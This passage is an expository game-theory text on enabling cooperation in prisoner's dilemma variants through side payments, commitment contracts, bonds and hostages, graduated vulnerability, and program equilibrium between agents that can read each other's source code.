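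If both players offer 3 in Game B, they could still both defect in the second stage, because neither gains by cooperating alone. But if Row foresaw this, he could offer 4.5 instead. Cooperating would then be Column's best choice whatever Row did, and Row would end up with 3 − 4.5 + 3 = 1.5, which is better than the 1 he would get from mutual defection. So if both players think far enough ahead, they won't follow offers of 3 with mutual defection. Charness and colleagues doubted that people in an experiment would reason this way.

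Even perfect foresight doesn't rule out mutual defection in Game B if the players start from lower offers. Suppose both offer nothing and defect, so that each gets 1. To make Column cooperate, Row would have to offer her more than 4. Even if he then defected, he would keep less than 5 − 4 = 1, so he gains nothing by raising his offer.

### What happened in the laboratory

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, ran the first experimental test. One player's payoffs were T = 9, R = 6, P = 3 and S = 0, and the other's were 11, 7, 4 and 0. The first player therefore had to offer 4 to offset the second player's temptation to defect, and the second had to offer 3. These amounts made both players indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and one more unit from each made cooperation strictly dominant. Cooperation nearly doubled, from 26% without offers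 to 50% with them, but players still defected half the time, even though the right offers would have removed any reason to defect.

Charness and colleagues chose harder games, in which suitable payments produce a stag hunt. They ran nine sessions of 16 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Three sessions used each game, two with payments and one without. The students played 25 rounds, with the computer drawing a new partner from a group of four each time. They knew both offers before choosing. These are the shares of choices that were cooperative:

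| | Without payments | With payments |
|---|---|---|
| First game | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| Second game | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| Third game | 10.8% | 42.9% |

On the scale used for Games A and B, one player's payoffs in the first game are close to those in Game B, with g = 1 and l of about 1.7. Payments worked least well in the third game, where l is 2 for one player and 3.5 for the other, and best in the second game, where l is lower. This fits the idea that people hesitate to cooperate when they would lose a lot if their partner defected, although three games are too few to rule out other explanations.

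The size of the offers also mattered. About 68% of the pairs of offers made mutual cooperation an equilibrium of the second stage. When a pair only just did so, leaving at least one player indifferent between cooperating and defecting, cooperation was 10 to 25 percentage points higher than when the offers fell short. When both offers exceeded the minimum, cooperation was another 18 to 38 points higher. Charness and colleagues compare a minimum offer to an offer of nothing in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Rejecting an offer of nothing costs the recipient no money and punishes the proposer.

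This makes paying exactly 2 in Game A look like poor practical advice. Row would probably do better to offer 2.5, since the extra half unit is small and means Column clearly gains by cooperating. If Column offers the same, Row loses nothing overall.

Equal offers also seemed to help. In the first game, among pairs of offers that could support cooperation in theory, both players cooperated 77% of the time when the offers were equal, 52% when the offers narrowed the gap between their payoffs, and 40% when the offers widened it. But the students chose the offers themselves, so part of the difference may reflect which students made equal offers. The students also had high grades or were studying mathematics or science, so they might have understood the mechanism better than most people would.

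Neither experiment tested whether people keep promises to pay, because the offers were binding. Outside the laboratory, someone has to hold the money, as with the escrow accounts and performance bonds used in property and construction.

### When arranging a commitment is costly

Drawing up a contract takes time and money, so a player might prefer to let others do it. Han, Pereira and Santos (2012), in *The Emergence of Commitments and Cooperation*, examined which strategies spread when proposing a deal is costly. Their model has four types of player:

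- Proposers ask their partner to commit to cooperating, and cooperate if the partner accepts.
- Plain cooperators accept any deal and always cooperate.
- Defectors refuse deals and always defect.
- Fake committers accept deals and then defect.

The players meet in random pairs and tend to copy those who earn more. If a partner refuses a deal, the two don't play, and both get 0, less the proposer's cost of arranging the deal. A partner who accepts and then defects pays the proposer compensation. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0, S = −1, an arrangement cost of 0.05 and compensation of 4, everyone proposed deals 77% of the time, and everyone refused them and defected 19% of the time. Fake committers and plain cooperators each accounted for 2%.

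Walking away is worth 0 in this model, the same as mutual defection, so a proposer who had to stay and defect would do as well as one who could leave. The result therefore carries over to Games A and B if players defect against anyone who refuses a deal.

Call the arrangement cost ε and the compensation δ. Two proposers split the cost on average, because either may be the one to pay it. One comparison in the model asks who earns more when proposers and fake committers are equally common. A proposer gets R − ε/2 from another proposer and S + δ − ε from a fake. A fake gets T − δ from a proposer and P from another fake. Proposers do better when

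δ > (T + P − R − S)/2 + 3ε/4

In Game A, compensation must exceed 1.5 plus three-quarters of the arrangement cost. In Game B, it must exceed 3 plus three-quarters of that cost, because the victim of a fake committer loses more.

*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) adds free-riders to the simple picture of honest and dishonest players. Free-riders cooperate when someone else proposes a deal and defect otherwise, so they never pay to arrange one. Raising the compensation doesn't deter them, because they keep every agreement they make. When proposers and free-riders are equally common, proposers do better only if the arrangement cost is below two-thirds of R − P, a limit of about 1.33 in both Game A and Game B.

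Proposers can deal with free-riders by insisting that the partner pay half the cost. This triples the limit on the cost, to 4 in our games. At a cost of 4, each player pays 2, which is the entire gain from cooperating.

The 2013 model also compared agreements with costly punishment, in which players give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors without any prior deal. When the arrangement cost was low, punishers had to impose a penalty of about 14, much harsher than the compensation in the agreements, to reach the same level of cooperation. Punishment worked better when the arrangement cost was high, because it also reached the free-riders. But punishment can also fall on cooperators, while compensation is owed only by players who break a deal they accepted.

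It also helps to find out whether a partner is interested before paying for the contract. *When agreement-accepting free-riders are a necessary evil for the evolution of cooperation* distinguishes proposers who pay only if the partner accepts from those who pay in advance. Someone who asks first, for example, avoids paying a lawyer to draft a contract that the partner would refuse.

### How commitments fail

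All these devices need someone or something to enforce the promise. Han, Pereira and Santos list four reasons to believe a commitment: the situation itself may make keeping it worthwhile, a third party may control rewards or penalties, the player may have staked his reputation on it, or emotions such as guilt may hold him to it. The first two change the payoffs directly, while the other two may leave the player free to back out. If nobody can say what a defector would lose and who would impose the loss, the promise is probably just talk. Low rates of payment, like those in Casari and Cason's experiment, are a clear warning that a promise may not be binding.

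An unreliable enforcer can still be enough if the compensation is large. Han and colleagues calculate average compensation by multiplying the amount by the chance that a victim receives it. In Game A with an arrangement cost of 0.4, this average must exceed 1.8, so if only 60% of cheated partners receive anything, the contract must specify more than 3. In Game B, it must specify more than 5.5.

Fake committers flourish when the penalty for breaking a deal is too small. They readily accept a deal and then defect, which makes them easy to recognise once play begins, but allowing players to make amends can let them back in. *Conditions for the Evolution of Apology and Forgiveness* (Lenaerts, Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues, 2016) describes a repeated version of the model in which players sometimes defect by mistake and can pay to apologise. Apologies helped honest players continue an agreement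 only if apologising cost more than about 1, the cost of cooperating. When apologies cost less, fake committers took over by repeatedly defecting and apologising.

Enforcement also requires some evidence of what the players did. Suppose Column pays Row when an inspector reports that Row cooperated. If the inspector reports cooperation 80% of the time when Row cooperates and 20% of the time when he defects, cooperating raises his chance of payment by 60 percentage points. To offset the temptation of 2, the payment must be at least 2/0.6, or about 3.3. If the inspector is equally likely to report cooperation whatever Row does, no payment will work. Partners in a joint venture may not be able to observe each other's effort, but Charness and colleagues suggest they could look at signs of it, such as investments made for the project.

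Another solution is to share the proceeds. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* uses contracts that transfer rewards between players. Contracts that dictate actions can be harder to specify or enforce. If each player in Game A gives the other 40% of whatever they receive, defecting against a cooperator yields 60% of 5, which is 3, the same as cooperating. Game B requires 50%, because for cooperation never to be the worse choice, it must also be at least as good as defection against a defector. Sharing at these rates has the same effect as the concern for the partner that made cooperation dominate in the previous section. The players still need to observe each other's earnings, because someone who hides income can avoid sharing it.

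A contract can also cost too much to be worthwhile. The two players in Game A gain 4 between them by cooperating, so a deal that costs 4 or more can't leave both better off. Even at a lower cost, too few people may propose deals, while plenty are happy to accept deals that others arrange.

A less obvious danger of side payments is that players can use them to manipulate each other. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie studied a more general form of the mechanism, which gives players more ways to do this because they can promise payments that depend on what both of them do. Suppose that in Game A Column offers Row a payment of 2 for cooperating, as she would under Varian's mechanism. Instead of making the matching offer, Row promises Column a payment of 2 whenever he cooperates, and 1.1 if he defects while she cooperates.

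| Game A after these offers | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

Row's first promise hands back the reward that Column offered him, so he has a reason to defect again. His second promise makes it just worthwhile for her to cooperate anyway. He gets 3.9 and she gets 1.1, although they could have had 3 each. This particular trick would not benefit Row in Game B, because he would have to give Column more than 4 to get her to accept being exploited. It works only when the temptation exceeds the exposure to exploitation. The players can prevent it by allowing payments only for the partner's cooperation, or by requiring both to sign before any promise takes effect.

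Players can also use commitment to extract concessions. Schelling described a house buyer who makes a binding bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a certain price. The seller must then accept that price or lose the sale. In Game A, Row could bind himself to cooperate only if Column cooperates and pays him 1.9. She gets 1.1 if she agrees and 1 if she refuses, so she agrees, and Row gets 4.9, taking nearly all the gain from cooperation.

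If Column makes the same demand at the same time, neither can meet the other's terms and both get 1. The ability to commit can therefore start a race to commit first, or cause a breakdown when both sides move too quickly. Dafoe and colleagues warn that some abilities that make cooperation possible are closely related to those used for coercion.

Comparing a deal with Column's payoff without one is a rough way to tell hard bargaining from coercion. In Game A she can always get at least 1 by defecting, so a demand backed only by the moves in the table can't push her below that. If Row can also threaten harm outside the table, she may accept less than 1, in which case she would have been better off if he couldn't commit.

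## Posting a bond: how much each side must stand to lose

A contract that promises compensation requires the victim to collect it from a partner who has already cheated. Players can avoid this problem if each posts a *bond*, something valuable that they put at risk before choosing and lose if they defect. It is also called a *hostage* in the literature, after the relatives whom medieval rulers handed over to guarantee a treaty. Neither player in Game A or Game B is initially exposed to retaliation, and a bond deliberately creates that exposure.

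### How large the bond must be

Suppose each player posts a bond worth K to its owner and loses it if they defect, whatever the other player does. Defecting against a cooperator then yields T − K instead of T, and mutual defection yields P − K instead of P. A cooperator keeps the bond, so R and S stay the same.

If the partner cooperates, cooperating is better when R > T − K, so the bond K must exceed T − R, the temptation. If the partner defects, cooperating is better when S > P − K, so the bond must exceed P − S, the exposure to exploitation. A bond that meets the first condition makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium. One that meets both makes cooperation dominant, so neither player needs to guess what the other will do.

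The temptation is 2 in both games, while the exposure to exploitation is 1 in Game A and 4 in Game B. Any bond above 2 therefore meets both conditions in Game A. In Game B a bond above 2 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but only a bond above 4 makes cooperation dominant.

| Size of each bond | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1** | Defection dominates | Defection dominates |
| **Between 1 and 2** | Chicken | Defection dominates |
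| **Between 2 and 4** | Cooperation dominates | Stag hunt |
| **Above 4** | Cooperation dominates | Cooperation dominates |

With bonds of 1.5 in Game A, one player may exploit the other. A bond that size is enough to stop a player from defecting against a defector, but too small to stop him from defecting against a cooperator.

In the stag hunt, a player should cooperate only if she is confident enough that her partner will. With bonds of K in Game B, the chance that he cooperates must exceed (4 − K)/2. This threshold is 75% with a bond of 2.5, 50% with a bond of 3 and 25% with a bond of 3.5. Posting more than the minimum is therefore worthwhile if the players have any doubts about each other. If they both cooperate, the only drawback of a larger bond is having to do without it for a while.

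### When only one player posts

Suppose Row posts a bond of 3 in Game A and Column posts nothing. Row has in effect promised to cooperate unconditionally, so Column defects and gets 5, and Row gets 0. His bond gives her no reason to post one too, since mutual cooperation would bring her only 3.

Game B is a little safer in this respect. Row's bond of 3 is smaller than his exposure to exploitation, so he would still defect against a defector. If Column posts nothing, both defect, and she gets 1 while Row gets 1 − 3 = −2. If she posts 3 as well, she can get 3 from mutual cooperation. She would post only if she expected Row to cooperate, and in that case she does best by cooperating too. Row still takes a risk by going first. The players can avoid the problem in either game by agreeing that neither bond takes effect until both have posted.

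### Who receives the bond

So far a defector's bond has gone to nobody, as if someone had burned it. It could go to the partner instead. These are Row's payoffs in Game B when both players have posted 3 and Column defects:

| Column defects | Bonds go to nobody | Bonds go to the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | −3 | 0 |
| **Row defects** | −2 | 1 |

Cooperating is worse by 1 under either rule, so the required size of the bond doesn't change. If both players defect under the second rule, they swap bonds. The table is the same as when players promise to pay each other for cooperating, with K in place of the payment.

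The rule makes a large difference to the victim, however. Without any bonds, each player would get 1. Compared with that, a cooperator whose partner defects loses 4 if the bonds go to nobody, but only 1 if he receives his partner's bond. A bond reduces the victim's loss only if it goes to him, and a bond of 4 would cover the loss completely.

Who receives a forfeited bond affects whether a cautious player will take part. Suppose Row intends to cooperate but thinks Column will defect with probability d, perhaps by mistake. If nobody receives her bond, he expects 3 − 6d, which beats 1 only when d is below one-third. If he receives it, he expects 3 − 3d, which beats 1 when d is below two-thirds.

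### Hostages in trade

Sometimes only one side has an opportunity to cheat. In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, the sociologist Werner Raub (2009) studies such cases with the *trust game*, which he describes as a one-sided prisoner's dilemma. A trustor first decides whether to trust a trustee. If she doesn't, each gets P. If she does, he can honour her trust, which gives each R, or abuse it, which gives him T and her S.

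In Raub's simplest model, the trustee can first post a hostage, which he loses only if the trustor trusts him and he abuses her trust. If the hostage is worth more than T − R to him, he will honour her trust, so she can safely trust him. With the payoffs of Game A or Game B, the hostage must be worth just over 2 to him. He is willing to post it because he then gets 3 instead of 1. The trustor's exposure to exploitation doesn't affect how large the hostage must be, because she moves first and can work out what he will do.

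Raub borrows an extreme example from Thomas Schelling. A kidnapper loses her nerve and wants to free her prisoner, but fears he will go to the police. The prisoner can reassure her by confessing to something she could use to blackmail him. Raub's own example is an employer who pays for training that makes an employee attractive to other firms. The employee can sign a contract to repay some of the cost if he leaves early. He can also buy a house near work, so that taking a distant job would mean moving again.

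In *Credible Commitments*, the economist Oliver Williamson (1983) made hostages part of a general account of trade. He argued that commitments matter mainly where people make specialised investments that they can't reverse. Suppose a supplier buys machinery that is useful only for one customer's product. The customer can then demand a lower price, because the supplier has nowhere else to sell. If the customer also invests in something that is worth little without this supplier, both have a reason to keep the relationship going. Williamson contrasts these reciprocal commitments, which support exchange, with threats that one side uses to gain an advantage over a rival.

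In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) argues that businesses govern their contracts mostly through private arrangements, and he criticises economists who assume that courts settle disputes effectively and at no cost. Bonds are therefore useful even in countries with good courts, because they can deter cheating that would be too expensive or difficult to prove to a judge.

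### Three functions of a bond

Raub's fuller model adds accidents and hidden differences between trustees. A bond can then remove the trustee's temptation, compensate the trustor, and signal what kind of trustee she is dealing with.

Compensation matters when things can go wrong even if the trustee is honest. The employee in Raub's example might fall ill, and the employer would lose her investment just as if he had resigned. In the model, the trustee loses his bond in this case too.

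Suppose that in Game B there is a 40% chance of an accident that lowers the trustor's payoff as much as a betrayal would, and that an honest trustee still gets 3 after an accident, less his bond. If the bond goes to nobody, the trustor expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.6. Withholding trust gets her 1, so she prefers that even if she is certain that the trustee is honest. If she receives a bond of 4 after an accident, she expects 0.6 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.2, so she trusts him.

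The trustee expects 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 1.4 from honouring her trust, 5 − 4 = 1 from abusing it and 1 from not posting the bond, so he posts the bond and honours her trust. But the bond now has an upper limit as well as a lower one. If it were below about 3.3, he would abuse her trust. If it were above 5, he would not post it, because he would expect to lose more through accidents than he gains from the deal. As accidents become more likely, the two limits move closer together, until they meet at 4 when the chance of an accident is 50%. Above 50%, no bond works.

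Raub's simple model, which leaves out accidents, awkwardly implies that a trustee would be willing to post a bond of any size. The upper limit on the bond may help explain why contracts that require employees to repay their training costs usually cover only part of those costs.

A bond can also act as a signal. Suppose some trustees have no opportunity to abuse trust, but the trustor can't tell who they are. With a bond of 1, a trustee who does have the opportunity could post it, abuse her trust and still keep 5 − 1 = 4. But if arranging the bond costs him more than 3, he is better off not posting and getting 1. A trustee without the opportunity gets 3 from the deal, so he will post if arranging the bond costs him less than 2. When both conditions hold, the trustor can trust anyone who posts, even though the bond is too small to remove the temptation.

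Posting a bond signals reliability only if it is less of a burden for reliable people than for unreliable ones. Buying a house near work may meet this condition, because it weakens an employee's bargaining position with distant firms, which matters only to someone who has or expects an offer from one. An ordinary cash deposit is a poorer signal, unless reliable people find it easier to raise the money.

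### What people do with bonds

In *Hostages as a Commitment Device*, Raub and Keren (1993) modeled hostage posting and tested the model empirically. Keren and Raub (1993) took the same approach in *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting*, with several experiments on the prisoner's dilemma. Raub reviews experiments on both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, including the one with Keren, and concludes that compensation has a strong effect on trust and cooperation.

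The effect of compensation suggests that people think their partner may defect even when the bond is large enough to deter it. If they were sure the bond would keep their partner honest, they wouldn't care who received a forfeited bond, because nobody would ever forfeit one. Their doubt would be sensible, since players in an experiment make mistakes and may misjudge their own interests. Someone designing a bond for real people should therefore give a forfeited bond to the victim where possible, even if burning it would in theory deter defection equally well.

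Raub also mentions work suggesting that people respond to the act of posting itself. A trustor may see a voluntary bond as kind and want to return the kindness, while a trustee who has posted one may want to behave consistently. If so, even a bond too small to change anyone's incentives might help, but relying on this would be risky with a partner who cares only about the payoffs.

### Raising one's own vulnerability

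In most of these examples, a rule decides when a player loses the bond. *Fostering cooperation through the enhancement of own vulnerability* (Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof, 2017) studies a prisoner's dilemma in which the partner decides. Players could voluntarily increase their vulnerability, which was the amount of harm the partner's punishment could do to them. Doing so in effect gave the partner a larger bond to hold.

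The experiment compared two ways for players to make themselves vulnerable. In the "Leap" version, each player chose a level of vulnerability but could not make it depend on the other's choice. In the "Gradual" version, players could raise their vulnerability in small steps and make each step depend on what the other had done. The experiment also included a baseline without punishment, in which early attempts at cooperation quickly failed.

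Vulnerability deters defection only if the partner is likely enough to punish it. In Game A or Game B, a player whose partner punishes defection half the time would need a vulnerability of more than 4 to offset a temptation of 2. Kopanyi-Peuker (2012) explained in a seminar on the study that both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can be equilibria even when punishment is likely. In theory, the players could therefore ignore the opportunity.

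The participants took some time to start making themselves vulnerable, but mutual cooperation then rose substantially. They learned to cooperate only when one of the two versions was available. Participants aiming for cooperation chose higher levels of vulnerability in Gradual than in Leap, as the theory predicted. Mutual cooperation was also more common in Gradual, and it was rarer for one player to cooperate while the other defected.

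The most likely reason is that Leap carries the same danger as posting a bond alone. Suppose in Game A each player punishes defection half the time, and Row chooses a vulnerability of 6. His expected penalty for defecting is 3, so he will cooperate. If Column has chosen zero, she can exploit him and get 5. A player who fears this will choose a lower level in Leap, perhaps one too low to reassure the other player.

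In Gradual, Row can raise his vulnerability by 1 and wait. If Column doesn't follow, he stops there. His expected penalty for defecting is only 0.5, so he can still defect to protect himself. If she follows, he has some evidence that she wants to cooperate, and he can take another step. People who want to cooperate can therefore reach a high level of vulnerability together without either having to get far ahead.

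### Starting with small stakes

Players can also build up their exposure by changing the stakes from one stage to the next. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, examined a prisoner's dilemma that two people played twice. In each stage, a player could take x tokens for herself or give her partner 3x, and the two values of x added up to 10. The players started small if the second value was larger than the first.

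With equal stakes, x is 5 in both stages. A player who cooperates in the first stage while her partner defects gets nothing, 5 tokens less than she would get from mutual defection. If x is 4 in the first stage and 6 in the second, this loss falls to 4. A first-stage defector also has more to lose, because mutual cooperation in the second stage is now worth 12 tokens more to him than mutual defection, up from 10 with equal stakes. By comparison, his temptation to defect in the first stage is only 4 tokens.

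But the players still know which round is last, so starting small doesn't make cooperation an equilibrium between selfish players. The theory behind the experiment assumes instead that some people prefer to cooperate if their partner is likely enough to do the same. Less trusting people then have a reason to cooperate in the first stage, to encourage their partner to cooperate in the second.

The first stake can be too small. As more of the total moves to the second stage, defecting there becomes more tempting. Cooperation in the first stage also becomes less informative, because a player gives up so little by cooperating that almost anyone might do it. A player who has cooperated with 1 token at stake hasn't shown much about what she will do with 9.

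The experiment combined older sessions, in which a computer set the stakes, with new ones in which the players proposed them. In most sessions, 22 people each played 20 of these two-stage games, with a new partner each time. In both conditions, pairs earned most when they kept 60% of the total for the second stage. A statistical estimate from the last ten rounds put the best share at 67% when the computer set the stakes and 62% when the players did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The players' proposals moved towards this range over time.

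Pairs also earned more when they had chosen to start small than when the computer had given them the same stakes. Andreoni and colleagues ask whether it helps to know that one's partner understands the situation. Players could only partly tell, because the computer picked one of the two proposals at random and didn't say whose it was. Another explanation is that people who propose a small start are also more willing to cooperate.

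The two experiments increase different potential losses. Gradual increases what a defector stands to lose, which gives the partner more protection over time. Starting small limits what a cooperator can lose at first but increases it later, when she can rely only on the partner's earlier behaviour. Where a bond is available, it makes sense to raise it before raising the stakes.

### How bonds fail

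The economist David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, uses old stories to illustrate several ways a bond can fail. In a Norse myth, the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir and promise to release him if he can't break free. Fenrir doesn't believe them, so the god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth as a guarantee. The gods leave Fenrir tied up, and Tyr loses his hand. The bond was too small, because keeping the wolf tied up was worth more to the gods than a hand. Tyr also bore the loss alone, while all the gods benefited from the betrayal. A company's bond has this second problem if the loss would fall on one employee.

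During England's twelfth-century civil war, King Stephen besieged a castle held by John Marshal. John asked for a three-day truce, promised to surrender if no help arrived, and handed over his son William as a hostage. He then used the truce to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill William, John replied that he had another son and could make more, but Stephen spared the boy.

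Friedman argues that Stephen overestimated how much John valued his son William. But John may also have guessed that Stephen wouldn't carry out the threat. Once John had broken his promise, Stephen had nothing to gain by killing a boy he had come to like. A bond deters less if the holder might not take it. Players can address this problem by making the loss automatic or letting the victim keep the bond.

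Letting the partner hold something valuable creates another danger, which is that she will keep it whatever happens. Friedman imagines a buyer who pays a deposit on rice for delivery in a month. The deposit gives the buyer a reason to accept the rice, but it also gives the seller a reason to keep the money and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays a deposit instead, the buyer has a reason to refuse delivery. In Game A, a partner who could keep a bond of 2.5 would gain more by keeping it than by defecting.

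Something valuable to the giver but useless to the holder, such as a son given as a hostage, avoids this temptation. But it doesn't compensate the holder if the giver cheats, and the holder may be reluctant to destroy it. A neutral third party who holds a cash bond and pays it to the victim avoids both problems, provided the players trust the third party and can show who defected.

Even a bond that nobody can seize may leave its owner open to abuse. The employee who buys a house near work is less free to leave if the employer then breaks her promises about pay or working conditions. Raub suggests that both sides post hostages when both can cheat. Here the employer could agree to pay a penalty if she breaks those promises.

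A player with less than 2 to lose can't post a large enough bond in Game A, however honest he is. Sometimes his partner can help create one. Raub notes that employers often pay an employee's moving costs on condition that he repays them if he leaves within two or three years. This gives the employee more to lose by leaving, without requiring him to put up money first. The repayment deters him only if he would be able to pay it.

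Dividing the deal into parts can also reduce the bond needed. If the players split Game A into ten equal parts and play them one after another, the temptation in each part is 0.2. A bond of 0.25 from each player is then enough, because the same bond can cover each part in turn and the players can stop dealing with each other if either loses it. This works for a delivery of rice, which the seller can send one sack at a time. It works much less well for building a bridge, because a bridge that is nine-tenths finished is worth very little.

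## Letting agents read each other's source code

Contracts and bonds usually need someone outside the game to enforce a promise or hold a deposit. Players who let computer programs choose for them may be able to cooperate without an outsider if each program can read the other's code before choosing.

Suppose Row and Column play Game A once, with the usual payoffs, by each submitting a program that reads the other program's text and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect". A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs in which neither player can gain by changing only their own program. Moshe Tennenholtz named the idea in 2004.

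In the original game, Column's move couldn't depend on Row's choice. Now her program can respond to the one he submits, so a program that always defects is no longer his best choice against every program she might submit.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces it to four works that appeared between 1984 and 2004, the last of them Tennenholtz's.

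If Column submits CliqueBot, Row gets 3 by submitting CliqueBot too. If he submits anything else, her program defects and he gets at most 1. The same holds for Column, so two CliqueBots are an equilibrium. They work equally well in Game B, because a CliqueBot never cooperates with a defector.

Unfortunately, the slightest difference in the text leads to mutual defection. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that a changed comment would be enough, although comments don't affect what a program does. Two of CliqueBot's inventors wrote versions that would have defected against each other. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues report in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that J. V. Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC, while Preston McAfee expressed his as a formula in mathematical logic.

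Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text of their programs. Otherwise, each player could give their program a list of acceptable partners, but would have to anticipate every program worth cooperating with.

Looking for superficial signs of cooperation is risky too. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who studies these games at Carnegie Mellon University, described an early programming tournament in which many entrants checked whether the other program contained particular words. As he remembered it, the winning program contained such words but defected anyway.

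### Cooperating when there is a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that would respond to what its opponent does, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. Their FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise, it defects. The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers that can also express statements about programs.

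FairBot cooperates only when there is a proof that the other program will cooperate, so nobody can exploit it if the axioms prove only true statements. A player facing FairBot then gets 3 if his program provably cooperates and at most 1 otherwise. Two FairBots are therefore an equilibrium with mutual cooperation, as long as each can prove that the other will cooperate.

It isn't obvious that two FairBots can cooperate with each other. Each cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will, so both cooperating and both defecting seem consistent with the code, just as they were when two players each promised to do whatever the other did.

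Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, settles the matter. It states that if a system of axioms can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for a particular statement X, it can also prove X itself. A consistent system therefore can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable. This is surprising, because one might expect the system to be able to prove "if X is provable, then X is true" for every X, including false ones.

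The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If L is provable, then X is true." Suppose the system can prove that if X is provable, then X is true. The argument then runs as follows:

1. If L is provable, the system can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof of X.
2. If X is provable, it is true, by assumption. So if L is provable, X is true.
3. That is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
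4. Since L is provable, it follows from step 2 that X is true. The system has therefore proved X.

For the two FairBots, let X be "both programs cooperate". If X is provable, there is a proof that Column's program cooperates, so Row's program finds it and cooperates. Column's program does the same, so X is true. This reasoning relies only on the two programs' code, so Peano arithmetic can reproduce it. By Löb's theorem, X is provable. Each program finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first showed this in an unpublished draft.

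It matters that FairBot needs a proof to cooperate rather than to defect. Suppose a program instead defects if it can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperates. Two such programs defect against each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. If mutual defection were provable, both would find the proof and defect. By Löb's theorem, mutual defection is therefore provable, so both defect.

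Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. They can also use somewhat different axioms, as long as the two sets of axioms have enough in common to carry out the argument.

A real program can't search for a proof forever, but it can check every proof up to a certain length. If the limit is high enough, two FairBots still cooperate. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which Andrew Critch developed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. If the limit is too low, FairBot defects and misses a chance to cooperate, but it still can't be exploited.

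### Defecting against unconditional cooperators

FairBot gets 3 when it cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to get the extra 2. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and that the other program defects against DefectBot, which always defects. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 5.

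PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for that second test. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, it must rule out FairBot finding a false proof that DefectBot cooperates. This requires assuming that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove, so PrudentBot adds that assumption as an axiom. Without this axiom, two PrudentBots would fail to cooperate with each other.

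These are Row's payoffs in Game A, with Column's program at the top:

| Row submits | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| **DefectBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **PrudentBot** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

For Game B, each 0 becomes −3. In both games, PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot and DefectBot against every program in the table. But it isn't the best reply to every possible program. Someone could write a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot, and FairBot would do better against it than PrudentBot would. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best program in any useful sense.

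LaVictoire and colleagues use a deliberately silly example to question whether FairBot's cooperation with CooperateBot is a virtue. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might cause a larger outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with an unconditional cooperator, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by going out and infecting her friends.

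The example works because nobody cares about the virus's interests, so the payoffs really are those of a prisoner's dilemma. PrudentBot also has a more practical advantage over FairBot. If everyone submits FairBot, CooperateBot does just as well and is much easier to write. Some players might switch to it, and DefectBot would become worth submitting once enough of them had switched. PrudentBot removes this danger by giving players a reason not to submit CooperateBot.

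### Running the other program

A more direct way to find out what a program will do is to run it. But if Row's program runs Column's, and Column's runs Row's, neither ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program he calls ε-grounded Fair Bot. With a small probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise, it runs the other program to see how that program would play against it, then makes the same move.

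When two of these programs meet, Row's may run Column's, which may run Row's again, and so on. Sooner or later, one of the runs cooperates outright. Each earlier run then copies the run it started, so both players always cooperate, even if ε is tiny. Oesterheld compares the program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.

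The probability ε must be low enough that the other player can't profit by exploiting the outright cooperation. Suppose Row submits this program in Game A and Column submits DefectBot. Row's program cooperates with probability ε, so Column expects 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε. This is no more than 3, the payoff from mutual cooperation, if ε is at most 1/2.

Column has a better option, though, which is to cooperate only some of the time. Suppose her program cooperates with probability x. Row's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x, because it either cooperates outright or copies a fresh run of hers. Her expected payoff works out as

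1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)x − (1 − ε)x²

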